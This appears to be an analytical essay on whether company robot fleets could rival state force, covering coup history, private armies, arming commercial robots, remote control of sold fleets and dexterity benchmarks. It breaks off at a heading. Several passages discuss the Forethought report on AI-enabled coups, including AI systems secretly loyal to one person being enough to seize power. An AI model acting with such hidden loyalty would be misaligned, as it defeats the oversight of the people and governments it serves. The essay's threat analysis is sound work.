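# Robotics capability thresholds that could make corporate fleets a rival to state force

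## What it would mean for a company's robots to rival state force

State force is the police, the military and the other armed bodies through which a government can compel obedience. A private body becomes a rival to state force when it can make the government's use of those bodies fail, or cost more than the government is willing to pay. No company's robots can do that to a functioning state in 2026. The possibility gets attention because firms are building robots in growing numbers, and because some researchers expect machines eventually to do nearly all the physical work that people do, soldiering included. The owner of a big enough fleet might then hold latent force, meaning coercive capacity that a civilian fleet could supply if somebody redirected it but does not supply in normal use. (Whether robot workers could become soldiers that easily is a separate matter, and a contested one.)

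This definition excludes many forms of corporate power. A company can gain influence over a government, sometimes strong influence, by lobbying, suing or threatening to move its factories abroad, but the government could still send the police. Rivalry depends on whether the company's robots could resist them.

### Why force has needed so many willing people

The usual starting point is *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), in which the German sociologist Max Weber defined the state by its means, since states have pursued almost every end. He described the state as the community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a territory. Others may use force only as far as the state permits. A licensed security firm therefore leaves the monopoly intact, however many guards it hires. A company would break it by using force that the state had forbidden and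 could not stop. Whether the state's claim succeeds is a question of fact, so the monopoly can hold in one district and fail in the next.

Weber also argued that a ruler needs material goods (weapons, vehicles, buildings) and an obedient staff to use force. The staff obey partly because they believe the ruler is legitimate, and partly for pay and honour, which they fear losing. Weber sorted states by who owned the equipment. A feudal vassal brought his own weapons and followers to the lord's war, so the lord had to share power. In the modern state no officer owns the guns, because princes spent centuries taking armies and offices away from their private holders. A corporate fleet strong enough to fight would partly reverse that history. Unlike the vassal, the company would not have to win the obedience of anyone in the field, because a robot is both equipment and staff.

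*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the AI strategy research institute Forethought, bases its case on rulers' dependence on other people. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, which spreads power through a society, and people's reluctance to carry out unlawful orders has checked rulers throughout history. The same dependence protects states against private armies. Raising a serious force takes many people and a long time, so somebody notices and the government shuts the project down while it is still weak. Forethought worries that AI could remove both obstacles, though it wrote that this would require AI much more advanced than any that existed in April 2025.

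After the fighting ends, new rulers still need engineers, clerks and farmers to cooperate so that the country keeps running. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote the report, gave Filan the example of soldiers in Ghana who took power, met discontent throughout society and eventually handed government back. Robots could in principle replace both the soldiers and the farmers, but there is no reason to expect them to become capable of both jobs at the same time.

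### Three levels of rivalry

"Could a company's robots beat the state?" has no single answer, because it runs together tasks that call for quite different fleets.

At the local level, a company resists enforcement at one site. Suppose a court orders a factory to close and police arrive to enforce the order. The company has its own charging points, technicians, spare parts and communications there, and its robots are already set up to navigate the site. They would not have to travel, handle much that was unfamiliar, or operate for long without support. They would only have to make forced entry more damaging than the government will accept. But the government has easier options than forcing its way in. It can arrest the directors at home, freeze the company's accounts and wait. Local rivalry therefore looks most plausible where the state is already weak or badly needs what the site produces.

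Contesting a capital city for days demands more of the machines in almost every respect. The fleet must leave its chargers and familiar floors to work in streets and buildings full of people who have not agreed to cooperate, and it must still be working on the third day while the government tries to cut its communications. But the fleet might not need to be large, for reasons evident from the history of coups.

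At the national level, the company must defeat a country's armed forces, including their aircraft, missiles, reserves and perhaps allies. More skilled robots would help, but success would depend mostly on whether the company had the industrial capacity to replace its losses. For illustration, a fleet of 100,000 robots that lost 2 per cent of its strength each day would shrink to about 55,000 after a month without replacements. Keeping it at full strength would take 2,000 new robots a day, or 730,000 a year, from factories that the company could not hide and the other side would certainly attack.

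Adding robots does not by itself move a fleet from one level to the next. A warehouse fleet could grow a hundredfold and be no closer to rivaling state force if its robots cannot leave the warehouse. How much a level matters also depends on which state the fleet is compared with, since a force that would barely trouble the French police might outmatch the whole army of a small country.

### How few soldiers a coup has needed

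On the capital-city level, Forethought's report states that coups have historically succeeded with just a few battalions where those troops could keep others from intervening. It cites three cases from a 2020 book by the political scientist Erica De Bruin: 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'ba of Gabon, 60 removed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. These forces were all much smaller than a few battalions, since one battalion usually has several hundred soldiers.

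The Gabonese coup should not count as a success, because French paratroopers put M'ba back in office within about two days. It happened in February 1964, not in 1963 as Forethought states. The South African journalist Ruth First (1970), in *The Barrel of a Gun*, lists it as a coup that French intervention reversed, and Marshall, in *Conflict Trends in Africa*, gives it the same outcome code as attempts that failed outright. The plotters met almost no resistance inside Gabon but had no way of keeping France out. The case is therefore good evidence for Forethought's proviso about intervention, but it does not show that 150 soldiers are enough.

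The general point, that a small force can seize power, still holds. First confirms the figure of 60 paratroopers in Dahomey and adds that Colonel Mobutu took the Congolese capital in 1960 with 200 men, more than anyone else controlled there at the time. In Ghana in 1966, by First's count, 500 troops from an army of 10,000 overthrew President Kwame Nkrumah. Robert Dowse puts that army at some 600 officers and 14,000 other ranks, which lowers the share from 5 per cent to about 3.4. Marshall records 27 deaths in the attack, but *Initial Measures of New Regime* (Keesing's Record of World Events, 1966) reports that many of the roughly 200 presidential guards in the fortified palace surrendered. Raw numbers can mislead, however. By First's account, Sierra Leone's entire army in 1968 was one battalion with fewer than fifty officers, so "a few battalions" would have outnumbered the national forces.

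In the conversation with Filan, Davidson explains why such small groups win by drawing on *Seizing Power*, a 2014 book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers do not want to kill one another, and above all they want to end up on the winning side, so each acts on a guess about what the rest will do. Plotters succeed by making their victory look already settled, and everyone else's silence then seems to confirm it. A minority can beat a majority that dislikes it this way, provided the members of the majority do not know how many they are. The stronger side can also lose. A review of Singh's book in War on the Rocks recounts the argument that the Soviet junta of August 1991 had far more power than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, who nonetheless convinced the army and the public that the junta was collapsing. Its members came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off their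 attack on the parliament.

Force plays a surprisingly small part in coups. In *Coup d'État*, Luttwak (2016) describes guns as "an aid to persuasion" and observes that coups rarely succeed when the guns are used much. According to De Bruin's book, as quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, plotters who coordinate well enough beforehand may only have to announce that they have taken power, without visibly moving any troops.

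A company should take little comfort from this record, because nearly all the people in it were insiders. They held rank, they could plausibly say that the army had changed its mind, and the soldiers they had to win over were colleagues. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, which draws on 150 countries over four decades, reports that existing military influence in government is by far the strongest predictor of coup risk. A robot firm has no such influence. Rival forces also tend to fight when they have something to lose. De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed when rulers balance the army with other security forces, mainly because this gives some soldiers a reason to resist. Company machines in the streets would probably give every soldier such a reason, and each soldier would also know which side the others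 were on. On Davidson's own account, a minority loses in that situation.

The comparison changes if the firm has allies inside the government, or if the state's own forces rely on the firm's machines. In the second case, the firm might have retained control, meaning that it could still command or update the robots after selling them. Davidson suggested to Filan that if 10 per cent of a country's AI systems were secretly loyal to one person and the other 90 per cent did nothing in a crisis, the 10 per cent would be enough. The same logic applied in Dahomey, except that here software, rather than hesitation, would keep the other forces from acting.

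### Two private armies

Companies have commanded armies before. The English East India Company began in 1600 as a trading venture with a royal charter, and later charters let it fortify its posts and wage war in Asia. Estimates of its army in the early 1800s run from about 150,000 to 260,000 men, mostly Indian soldiers, called sepoys, under British officers. The company, often with help from Crown regiments, defeated Mysore, the Marathas and eventually the Sikh kingdom, which made it more than a rival to those states at the national level.

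The East India Company's army did not make it a rival to the British state. Parliament put the company's government of India under ministers' supervision in the 1770s and 1780s, and later took away its trading monopoly. In 1857 much of the company's Bengal army mutinied, and the company needed Crown troops to suppress the rising. The next year Parliament passed an act transferring the company's territories and forces to the Crown. The company petitioned against the act and then obeyed it. It had little choice, because its directors and shareholders lived in Britain, its charter needed Parliament's renewal, and its officers were the Crown's subjects. Obedient robots would have prevented the mutiny, but Parliament would still have had power over the directors.

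The Wagner Group, a Russian private military company led by Yevgeny Prigozhin, turned on its own state in June 2023. The defence ministry was pressing Wagner's fighters to sign contracts that would have ended the group's independence. On the night of 23 June, Prigozhin's men crossed from Ukraine and occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, a city of about a million people, almost without resistance. A column drove north, shot down several military aircraft and came, by Prigozhin's account, within 200 kilometres of Moscow. Prigozhin claimed to have 25,000 men, but reported British estimates were closer to 8,000. The president of Belarus brokered a deal that stopped the march about a day after it began. Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months later.

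For a day, Wagner went beyond local rivalry and threatened the capital, though it never fought for control of it. The group had depended on the state for nearly everything. President Putin said afterwards that the government had fully funded it, at about 86 billion roubles (roughly a billion dollars) in a year. Its heavy weapons came from the army, and it had recruited in prisons with official permission. Its advance also depended on state forces holding back. They did, but no important unit joined the march, and Putin called it treason on television that morning, so people never came to believe that Prigozhin was bound to win.

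Both cases suggest that anyone who claims that a force rivals a state should say which state and for how long. The government had licensed one of these forces and paid for the other, and each was strong largely for that reason. This counts against the idea that a private army would grow up outside the state and then confront it.

### What counts as a threshold

A capability threshold is a level of performance beyond which a fleet can do something new in kind. If every robot needs its own remote operator, for example, doubling the fleet means doubling the operators, any of whom can refuse. Better cameras or a faster walk don't change this. Robots cross a threshold when they can finish a mission with nobody steering, because the fleet can then grow without more willing people.

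News about robots tends to blur three kinds of evidence for such a change: laboratory demonstrations, reliable performance and wide deployment. A demonstration shows that a machine has done something at least once, usually in conditions its makers chose. Showing reliability requires a success rate over many attempts, with failures and human rescues counted. Even a low error rate can make a robot unreliable on long jobs. A robot that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake, will complete a 100-step job on only 37 per cent of its attempts. At 99.9 per cent per step, it completes about 90 per cent. Wide deployment concerns how many machines are at work, and where. Larger fleets are also harder to support. If each robot needs rescuing once a day, a fleet of ten is a nuisance to run, but a fleet of 50,000 needs a large staff of rescuers. Crossing a capability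 threshold shifts the balance between a firm and a state only when reliable machines exist in large numbers.

Six candidate capability thresholds recur in discussions of robot fleets. Dexterity is the ability to handle varied objects correctly and at useful speed. Without it, robots can do only jobs that engineers have arranged around them. Autonomy without remote operators would let a few people direct many machines. Operation under jamming would keep a fleet working when someone jammed the radio signals it uses for communication or satellite positioning. Self-charging and self-repair would allow self-sustainment, meaning the fleet could stay charged, maintained and repaired without human workers. Mass production would make the fleet large and replace its losses. Robots that build robots would help expand the fleet and could shorten its doubling time, the time it takes for the number of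 machines to double.

None of the six looks sufficient alone for rivalry, even at the local level. Which ones are necessary depends on the level. A company holding one factory doesn't need self-repair, because it has technicians on site. To last for days in a capital, a fleet almost certainly has to tolerate jamming, since the opposing government will try it early. At the national level, it is hard to see how a company could manage without mass production, whether its own or a friendly state's.

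Many of the conditions have substitutes. Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, can replace autonomy as long as the radio link survives. Human mechanics can replace self-repair, and ordinary factories can replace robots that build robots. But with these substitutes, the company again needs the cooperation of people, as Weber's ruler did. Operators and mechanics can refuse to work, and factory workers can alert journalists. A threshold's importance therefore depends partly on how many people could still refuse to cooperate after a fleet had crossed it.

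## Whether robots built for work could be used for coercion

The boldest case that robot workers double as soldiers is *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?* (2026), a short essay from RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts rapid technological disruption. RethinkX argues that general-purpose robots have bodies that suit an army about as well as a warehouse, and that they can learn new jobs from a software update instead of years of training. It expects a modern economy to need millions or tens of millions of them, more than the number of soldiers in any human army so far. Because nobody would have to recruit or drill these robots, the whole workforce could, in its view, change roles "in an afternoon". RethinkX concludes that a country that runs its economy on robots would have a standing reserve of soldiers, whether or not it had planned one.

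Work robots and military robots are less alike in body than this suggests. Andreas Urbanski, who has worked for Google and Airbus, wrote *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence* as a 2026 guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute. He expects most military robots to scout, clear mines and haul supplies, and expects the ones that fight to be four-legged machines, aircraft and boats. Likewise, the robots that soldiers and border agents use now have wheels, tracks or four legs because such machines are simple, cheap and expendable, according to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son*. A humanoid that costs $150,000 and falls over on rough ground lacks those advantages. RethinkX's case is stronger for support work, since a robot that can carry boxes for a retailer could probably carry them for an army too, at least on a decent floor.

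Urbanski thinks civilian and military robots can use many of the same parts, including motors, batteries and sensors. That affects what an industry could switch to making in a long war, but it doesn't turn the robots already stocking shelves into troops.

Software gives robots an advantage over human recruits, because once one robot has a skill, an update can copy it to every compatible robot. But somebody has to develop the skill first. InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) reports that Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco company that openly markets its Phantom humanoid for war, says its latest control system can learn an operation from as few as 60 human demonstrations. Even if that is right, learning one operation is much less demanding than coping with people who are trying to stop the robot. An earlier Phantom failed to finish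 loading mortar shells in 15 minutes during a visit in July 2026, according to Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026). The same article quotes Giuseppe Loianno, a roboticist at Berkeley, who puts the gap between the market's expectations and the technology at "a decade or even more". That is one researcher's guess and shouldn't carry much weight. The failed loading is better evidence, because the company had chosen that task to show what its robot could do.

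Large fleets of humanoid robots are still a forecast. According to the RUSI commentary, the market leaders in humanoids, the Chinese firms Unitree and AgiBot, each sold more than 5,000 robots in 2025, while all American makers together sold fewer than 500. Factories have far more industrial robots, but most are arms bolted to the floor.

Even if millions of robots are deployed, they will be busy working. A company that pulled 100,000 of them out of its customers' warehouses would stop deliveries the same day, and every customer would know that something had happened. A government in a national emergency might accept that kind of loss, but a company would be giving up its income just when it most needed money.

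RethinkX itself narrows the claim about speed. By "army" it means the capacity for one, and it grants that combat use would still require weapons, secure command and hardening (making a machine tough enough for weather, rough handling and attack). Only the software, then, could be changed in an afternoon. Someone would still have to buy the weapons and refit each robot, and these are the steps that a government is most likely to notice. On RethinkX's account, a lethal robot force would therefore give quite a lot of warning, although Forethought worried that a machine force might give none of the warning that raising a human army gives.

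### Arming commercial robots

Militaries have already put weapons on four-legged robots. RethinkX, citing Military.com, reports that the US Marine Corps has tested quadrupeds with remote weapon systems and an anti-tank rocket launcher, and that the Chinese army brought a rifle-armed robot dog to an exercise in Cambodia in 2024. In February 2026, a state-linked Chinese firm took a production-ready robot dog, built for export and carrying four anti-tank missiles, to a defence show in Riyadh.

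In October 2022, the robotics companies Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter against weaponising general-purpose robots. They promised not to weaponise their own general-purpose robots or the software behind them, and not to support anyone else in doing so (Fortune, 2022). The immediate worry was individuals rather than armies. The Robot Report, which reprinted the letter, quotes Boston Dynamics' chief executive, Robert Playter, on "makeshift efforts by individuals" to arm robots that anyone could buy.

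The promise binds only the companies that made it, and Unitree's experience since then shows that it may not keep even their robots out of military use. Several armies have modified commercial quadrupeds from makers such as Unitree, according to RethinkX, although Unitree says that it never authorised this and does not support lethal use. Urbanski, however, names Unitree among the commercial firms that Chinese incentives and procurement platforms have turned into army suppliers, and The Next Web reports that the Pentagon added it to a list of Chinese military companies in February 2026. Unitree's objection may be sincere but unenforceable, or it may be less than sincere, but either way it has not stopped buyers from adapting the robots for their own purposes.

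These cases support part of RethinkX's argument, since they show that people can arm a commercial design. They are much weaker evidence that a company could rival the state. The armed machines belong to armies or were built to sell to them, and armies have their own weapons, firing ranges and engineers. If anything, the makers' products have strengthened state force.

### Foundation's Phantom

Foundation rejects the 2022 position. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, said in Assembly Magazine's *Start-up Aims to Make Humanoid Robots for Military* (2025) that pretending robots don't need weapons "sounds virtuous on face value, but it really isn't". Mike LeBlanc, a co-founder and former Marine, told Campbell (2026), in *March of the Machines*, that there is "a moral imperative" to send robots to war in place of soldiers. The company's stated policy is that a human operator keeps the final decision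 on lethal force.

The company is a useful test because it began with the civilian version of the idea. It was pitching humanoids for factories and warehouses in 2024 and moved towards defence over the course of 2025, so its engineers have had to find out how far apart the two jobs are. (At least two employees quit over the change, a former colleague told Focal News, which is a small example of the refusals that any private army has to reckon with.)

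One startup could not simply adapt its humanoid work robot for military use. In June 2026, eWeek's *Trump-Linked Startup Tests Humanoid Robots for Future Military Missions* described the first model, the MK-1, as far from ready for a battlefield: it could carry only about 20 kilograms (44 pounds), had no waterproofing and lacked the battery life for long deployments. No update could fix these problems, so the company had to design a second model, the MK-2, which it unveiled in November 2026 with protection against rain and dust and a claimed payload of 91 kilograms. The company's defence work focuses on logistics for now, though InternetUA reports that it does not rule out armed versions if the US military asks for them.

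Foundation's production plans have fared worse than its design. In December 2025 the company planned to build 40 robots that year, 10,000 in 2026 and 40,000 in 2027. The 2026 target was a 250-fold increase in one year, on total funding that The Next Web put at roughly $21 million. By mid-September 2026 the company had deployed around ten robots, according to Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers* (2026). Initial production of the MK-2 is now due to start in early 2027, and the founders have spoken of making 5,000 robots that year, an eighth of the original target for that year.

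Even 5,000 looks doubtful. *Robot-Soldier Startup Foundation Erupts in Founder Lawsuit as CEO Fires Co-Founder* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Foundation missed its payroll on 30 October, later paid a month of back wages, and then missed November's payroll for most workers. Pathak fired LeBlanc on 25 November after a dispute over a $4.6 million company loan that Pathak had used to buy a house, and LeBlanc sued. No court has ruled on either man's claims. LeBlanc alleges in his complaint that the company owes vendors and creditors about $7 million. *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* (Focal News, 2026) reports that a South Korean manufacturer had already sued in August over $1.25 million in unpaid costs, after taking an order for components for just 100 robots.

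Foundation's military record is also thinner than much of the coverage implies. Several outlets reported that it sent two robots to Ukraine for testing in February 2026. A journalist who travelled with the team told Focal News that the robots never crossed the border, and Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology organisation, confirmed that no demonstration took place. The widely reported figure of $24 million in Pentagon contracts is also disputed. Focal News searched federal spending records and found no such contract with Foundation, only four contracts with a subsidiary, worth $3.22 million in total. But eWeek's *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration* (2026) cites federal data, reviewed by NBC Bay Area, that showed at least $18 million. The two counts may include different contracts, and nobody has publicly reconciled them.

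A richer and better-run company might still succeed. The US Army is interested enough to run a contest, open to large and small firms, for adapting humanoids to soldiers' needs (U.S. Army, *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers*). But Foundation's difficulties undercut the idea that work robots can be converted quickly to military use. The company designed its robot for the military and sought out military customers, yet late in 2026 it had about ten machines in use. Its business also depends on selling to the state, much as Wagner's did.

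### Who commands a robot after it is sold

RethinkX writes about nations. Who owns the robots hardly matters to a nation, because its government can seize them in an emergency, and RethinkX lists the seizure of privately owned robots among its concerns. But whether a company could use its robots for coercion depends on who can give them orders.

Making, owning and operating a robot are separate roles, though people often treat them as one. The maker builds the machine, the owner has legal title and can sell or scrap it, and the operator sets its daily tasks. If a logistics firm rents robots from a leasing company that bought them from a manufacturer, all three firms could call the fleet theirs. The maker may retain a great deal of control after the sale or none, depending on the contract and on how the buyer has set up its network.

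Suppose, with invented numbers, that a maker has sold a million robots. Of these, 100,000 have worn out or sit in storage. Big customers own 750,000, test every update before installing it, and can refuse one. Armies and other secretive buyers own another 100,000 and have cut the maker's connection completely. That leaves 50,000 robots that install whatever the maker sends. If 20,000 of those are abroad, 30,000 remain in the maker's own country, and if 3 per cent of those are in the capital, the maker can reach 900 robots there. They are scattered around shops and homes, some charging and some in the middle of chores.

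A rival company that had built only 100,000 robots, but leased them all out at home and operated them itself, would control more than three times as many in the country as the firm that sold a million. Sales figures are therefore a poor guide to the force a company could call on, and the number of robots it leases would be more useful. Foundation both sells and leases its Phantom robot, at about $150,000 to buy or $100,000 a year to lease, according to The Next Web.

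The weak point in the example is the figure of 750,000. If most buyers let updates install automatically, as most people do with their phones, the maker could reach most of the fleet. Nine hundred robots is also a substantial number, given that 60 paratroopers were enough in Dahomey, although the paratroopers were insiders who arrived together and knew what they were doing. After reaching the robots, the maker would still need an update containing a skill that works, and engineers willing to write it. The robots' own AI might also be built to refuse unlawful orders.

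Switching robots off is much easier than making them fight, because it takes one instruction and no new skill. If a police force or an army's supply system relied on a maker's robots, and the maker could disable them, it could make state force fail without using a robot against anyone. This would not make the maker's fleet an army, but it would meet the definition of rivalry until the state had replacements.

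Enforcing the 2022 pledge would also add to robot makers' own power. To stop buyers from arming its robots, a maker would need some way to detect the misuse and shut the machines down remotely.

Control over a fleet also depends on who controls the company. Elon Musk raised this issue on Tesla's earnings call of 22 October 2025, two weeks before shareholders voted on a pay package worth up to $1 trillion in stock. Answering a shareholder's question about the difficulties of bringing Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, to market, Musk said he worried that he might build an enormous robot army and then be ousted. He asked, "do I have at least a strong influence over that robot army?" Fore (2025), in *Elon Musk defends $1 trillion pay package*, reported that the package could raise his stake from 13 per cent to nearly 29 per cent. Musk said that voting control in the mid-20s would be enough, and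 would still let shareholders fire him if he went "insane". He was angry at ISS and Glass Lewis, two firms that advise investors on how to vote, because they had recommended rejecting the plan.

In context, "army" seems to mean just a very large number of robots, and Musk said nothing on the call about using them for force. Electrek's *Elon Musk says he needs $1 trillion to control Tesla’s robot army*, which is openly hostile to him, treats his switch from "control" to "strong influence" as a hasty correction of a slip. That seems unfair, since Musk had drawn much the same distinction in a post early in 2024, when he asked for about 25 per cent of the votes. Electrek's other objection is better. Whoever controls an army has to be removable, and a quarter of a company's votes gives a lot of protection against removal. Still, the other shareholders can outvote someone with a quarter of the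 shares. Foundation's shareholders can't outvote Pathak, who according to Faisal is the only board member and owns most of the stock, though Foundation's fleet is about ten robots.

### Coercion without weapons

Most of the obstacles described so far concern killing. A fleet could also coerce people by watching them, guarding a site, blocking a road or occupying a building. A work robot needs less conversion for any of these tasks than for combat.

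Watching people requires the least capability. Robots that move around on their own usually carry cameras already (the first Phantom has eight), and a company that receives the pictures could learn much about what the police were doing nearby. Foundation has tried to sell this ability to the government. In *Humanoid robots pitched to DHS for southern border surveillance* (2026), Pathak tells Fox News Digital that Phantoms could patrol rugged country along the US border and alert federal agents to people crossing, leaving the agents to stop them. The Department of Homeland Security replied that it had no pilot or contract with the company.

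Guard robots generally detect intruders and alert a human guard or, ultimately, the police. A company defending its factory against a court order would have nobody to call when the police came to enforce it. It would need robots that could hold people back by themselves, which are a different product from a mobile camera.

Human blockades work largely because officers don't want to injure the people in them, and robots lack that protection. A robot needs little skill to block a doorway, because a 180-pound machine is an obstacle whatever its software. But police can drag it away or wreck it without hurting anyone, and the worst that follows is a claim for damages. RethinkX argues that robots make force more tempting by sparing citizens' lives, and this applies equally to force used against robots. If the robots fight back and injure officers, they give the government a reason to send the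 army. An unarmed fleet that resists the state therefore seems more likely to delay it than to defeat it.

Delaying the authorities can sometimes help whoever controls the robots. If robots occupied a power station or port that the country badly needs, the police might hesitate to start a struggle that could damage the equipment, and the company could use that time to bargain. In a capital, robots occupying a ministry for one morning might help plotters who already had allies in the army look as if they had won. If the plotters had no such allies, soldiers would probably clear the robots out.

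Occupying a building for a week is harder than any of this, even with no weapons involved. People inside and outside will lock doors, pile up furniture and cut the power. The robots would have to clear the way, move supplies and change batteries in rooms nobody had arranged for them, so the fleet would be limited by how well its robots can handle objects.

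## General-purpose dexterity

Robots need dexterity to clear doorways and change batteries in an unfamiliar building. Dexterity is a candidate threshold because of the variety of objects and jobs it covers. A fleet trained for three jobs can do only those three, however many robots it has. If it could handle whatever objects and tasks it encountered, it could move from shelving to freight, or to violence, without new training or a specially arranged workplace. RethinkX assumes this ability when it imagines a workforce changing roles in an afternoon.

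Other abilities are often mistaken for dexterity. Industrial arms are strong and precise, but most grip the same part in the same place all day. Humanoids that dance or play football show agility, which is control of the whole body in motion, but neither activity requires them to pick anything up. Skill at one rehearsed task is the hardest to tell apart from dexterity. A robot that can fold the shirt it trained with, on the table it trained at, may fail with a different shirt, and a video of one success won't show that.

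### Measuring dexterity

*A Benchmark of Dexterity for Anthropomorphic Robotic Hands* (Liconti, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes POMDAR, a benchmark that measures a hand's dexterity by its performance on 18 physical tasks. Makers often advertise a hand's number of joints, which shows only what it might be able to do. Any laboratory can make the tasks on a 3D printer. They are based on catalogues of human hand use, which list 14 patterns of finger movement and 33 types of grip. In twelve tasks the fingers manipulate something, for example by working scissors or removing a screw. In the other six the hand picks up an object and moves it. Rods and rails guide most of the objects in the manipulation tasks, so that arm movement cannot replace finger movement.

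The score for each task is 0.8 × correctness + 0.2 × speed. Correctness ranges from 0 to 1. In some tasks it is the share of notches on a rod that the object passes on its way up. In the grasping tasks, a hand earns 0 if it never lifts the object, 0.5 if it drops the object on the way, and 1 if it delivers it. Speed is the average time of six volunteers divided by the robot's time. A robot that finishes a task perfectly but takes four times as long as the volunteers scores 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.85.

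Liconti and colleagues gave correctness most of the weight because robot hands still fail often. But the formula gives speed too little weight for judging a workforce. A robot that took ten times as long as a person would still score 0.82, and its owner would need ten of them to match one worker's output.

The published scores also come from a human operator who wore motion-capture gloves to control several versions of one robot hand. They therefore measure the hand, the gloves and the operator together, and give little idea of what a robot could do alone. But comparing the versions does show some effects of hardware. A third finger made grasping much better, while going from three fingers to five added little unless the fingers could also spread sideways.

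Hardware has become less of an obstacle anyway. Pei (2026), in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, reports that a hand with 22 independently driven joints now sells for about $6,500, whereas the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a long-standing research model, costs more than $100,000. Wear may be a bigger problem than price. One maker claims that its hand lasts for more than 300,000 grasps, which sounds like a lot, but at one grasp every ten seconds it amounts to about five weeks of continuous work. (Dexterous hands also need many extra motors and gearboxes, which matters for mass production.)

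### Learning from demonstrations

Most of the recent progress in controlling robot hands has come through learning from demonstration. An operator steers a robot through a short task hundreds of times while a computer records the camera images and the robot's movements. A neural network then learns to predict the operator's next movements from the current images. When the robot works alone, it carries out the predicted movements for about a second, then takes new images and predicts again.

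Developers of the strongest systems start with a network that has already learned something about everyday objects, such as teapots, from text and pictures. They train it on recordings from many robots and tasks, and then on demonstrations of the particular job. Engineers call the result a vision-language-action model.

Success depends heavily on the number of demonstrations. In *HandsOn*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) trained one such model to put a ball in a bowl in simulation. With 10 demonstrations it succeeded in 7 of 100 attempts, and with 438 it succeeded in 83. When the same model learned to cut with scissors, its successes rose from 1 to 44. Both success rates were still rising when the demonstrations ran out, so more data would probably have helped. But someone has to collect that data for each new task, and a fleet that needs hundreds of demonstrations to learn to use scissors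 is not yet general-purpose.

### Results up to late 2026

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published the "Humanoid Olympic Games", a set of 15 household tasks in five events, each with a bronze, silver and gold challenge. He expected the hardest to remain unsolved for a year or more. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that the robotics company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months.

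Physical Intelligence's own account, *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), is more modest. The company's robots earned gold in three events (going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan) and silver in the other two (turning a sock inside out and picking up mock dog mess with a bag). The post shows eleven tasks, but ten is the fairer number because one task, peeling an orange with a tool, broke Holson's rules and the company does not count it.

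The robots succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts on average, or 72 per cent with credit for partial progress. Engineers tuned the model separately for each task, using less than nine hours of data for most of them. This small amount of data suggests that a company could teach a fleet a new household skill in days, if it accepted a failure rate of about half. A comparison model without the earlier robot training completed none of the tasks. These results are a year old, and Physical Intelligence describes π0.7, a model it released in April 2026, as a step-change in generalisation.

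*Towards a General Humanoid Loco-Manipulation Model via Egocentric Whole-Body Human Data Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a smaller set of tasks on a walking humanoid, the Unitree G1. The researchers, from Alibaba and Sichuan University, recorded 500 hours of everyday activity by people wearing a head-height camera and body trackers, and converted the movements into training data for the robot. They then added demonstrations on the robot itself. The robot attempted four tasks ten times each: disposing of bottles, storing toys, carrying boxes and placing chairs. It succeeded in 25 of the 40 attempts, or 62.5 per cent, while the best rival model succeeded in 16. Without the human recordings, its success rate was 15 per cent. The robot made less progress with objects that it had never handled itself, even when people had handled them in the recordings.

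The highest success rate comes from a factory trial. Google DeepMind's Carolina Parada (2026) introduced the company's latest robot model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* in November 2026. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid called Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bulk bins and sorted them into containers in the order the line needed, succeeding 96 per cent of the time. Google did not disclose the number of attempts, how long they took or the pace of the line. If the figure is per bracket, a person would still have to correct about 40 in every thousand.

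In its laboratory tests of more than 200 tasks, the gains over the earlier model were large but uneven. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), success at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0 to 93 per cent, and at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0 to 52 per cent. Five-fingered hands had looked even weaker in July, when Google released Gemini Robotics 2. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a humanoid succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 per cent of attempts to screw one in. The difference is presumably that screwing a bulb in requires lining up the thread, the sort of close fit that defeats robots in other tasks.

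HandsOn gives the broadest picture of robot dexterity and the least favourable. Luo and colleagues built 66 simulated tasks for robot arms with 20-jointed hands, and had people complete each one by remote control to confirm it was possible. They trained eight models on about 15,000 demonstrations of 50 of the tasks, then gave each model 100 attempts per task. The best model succeeded in 29.1 per cent of attempts on average. The easiest task was spinning a toy aeroplane's propeller through three turns, which the models managed in 75 to 95 per cent of attempts. No model ever scooped up a marble with a spoon, lined up blocks with a set square or set a timer. Overall, picking things up and putting them down worked in about a third of attempts, using a tool on another object in 2.9 per cent, and precise fits such as putting a peg in a hole in 2.2 per cent.

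The other 16 tasks had no demonstrations. Some involved new objects or soft materials, and some combined steps that the models had been trained on. The best of the trained models succeeded in 0.9 per cent of attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6, a general-purpose model that had been given none of the demonstrations, succeeded in 1.9 per cent of attempts on these tasks and 5.2 per cent on the original 50.

### Why the percentages do not form a ranking

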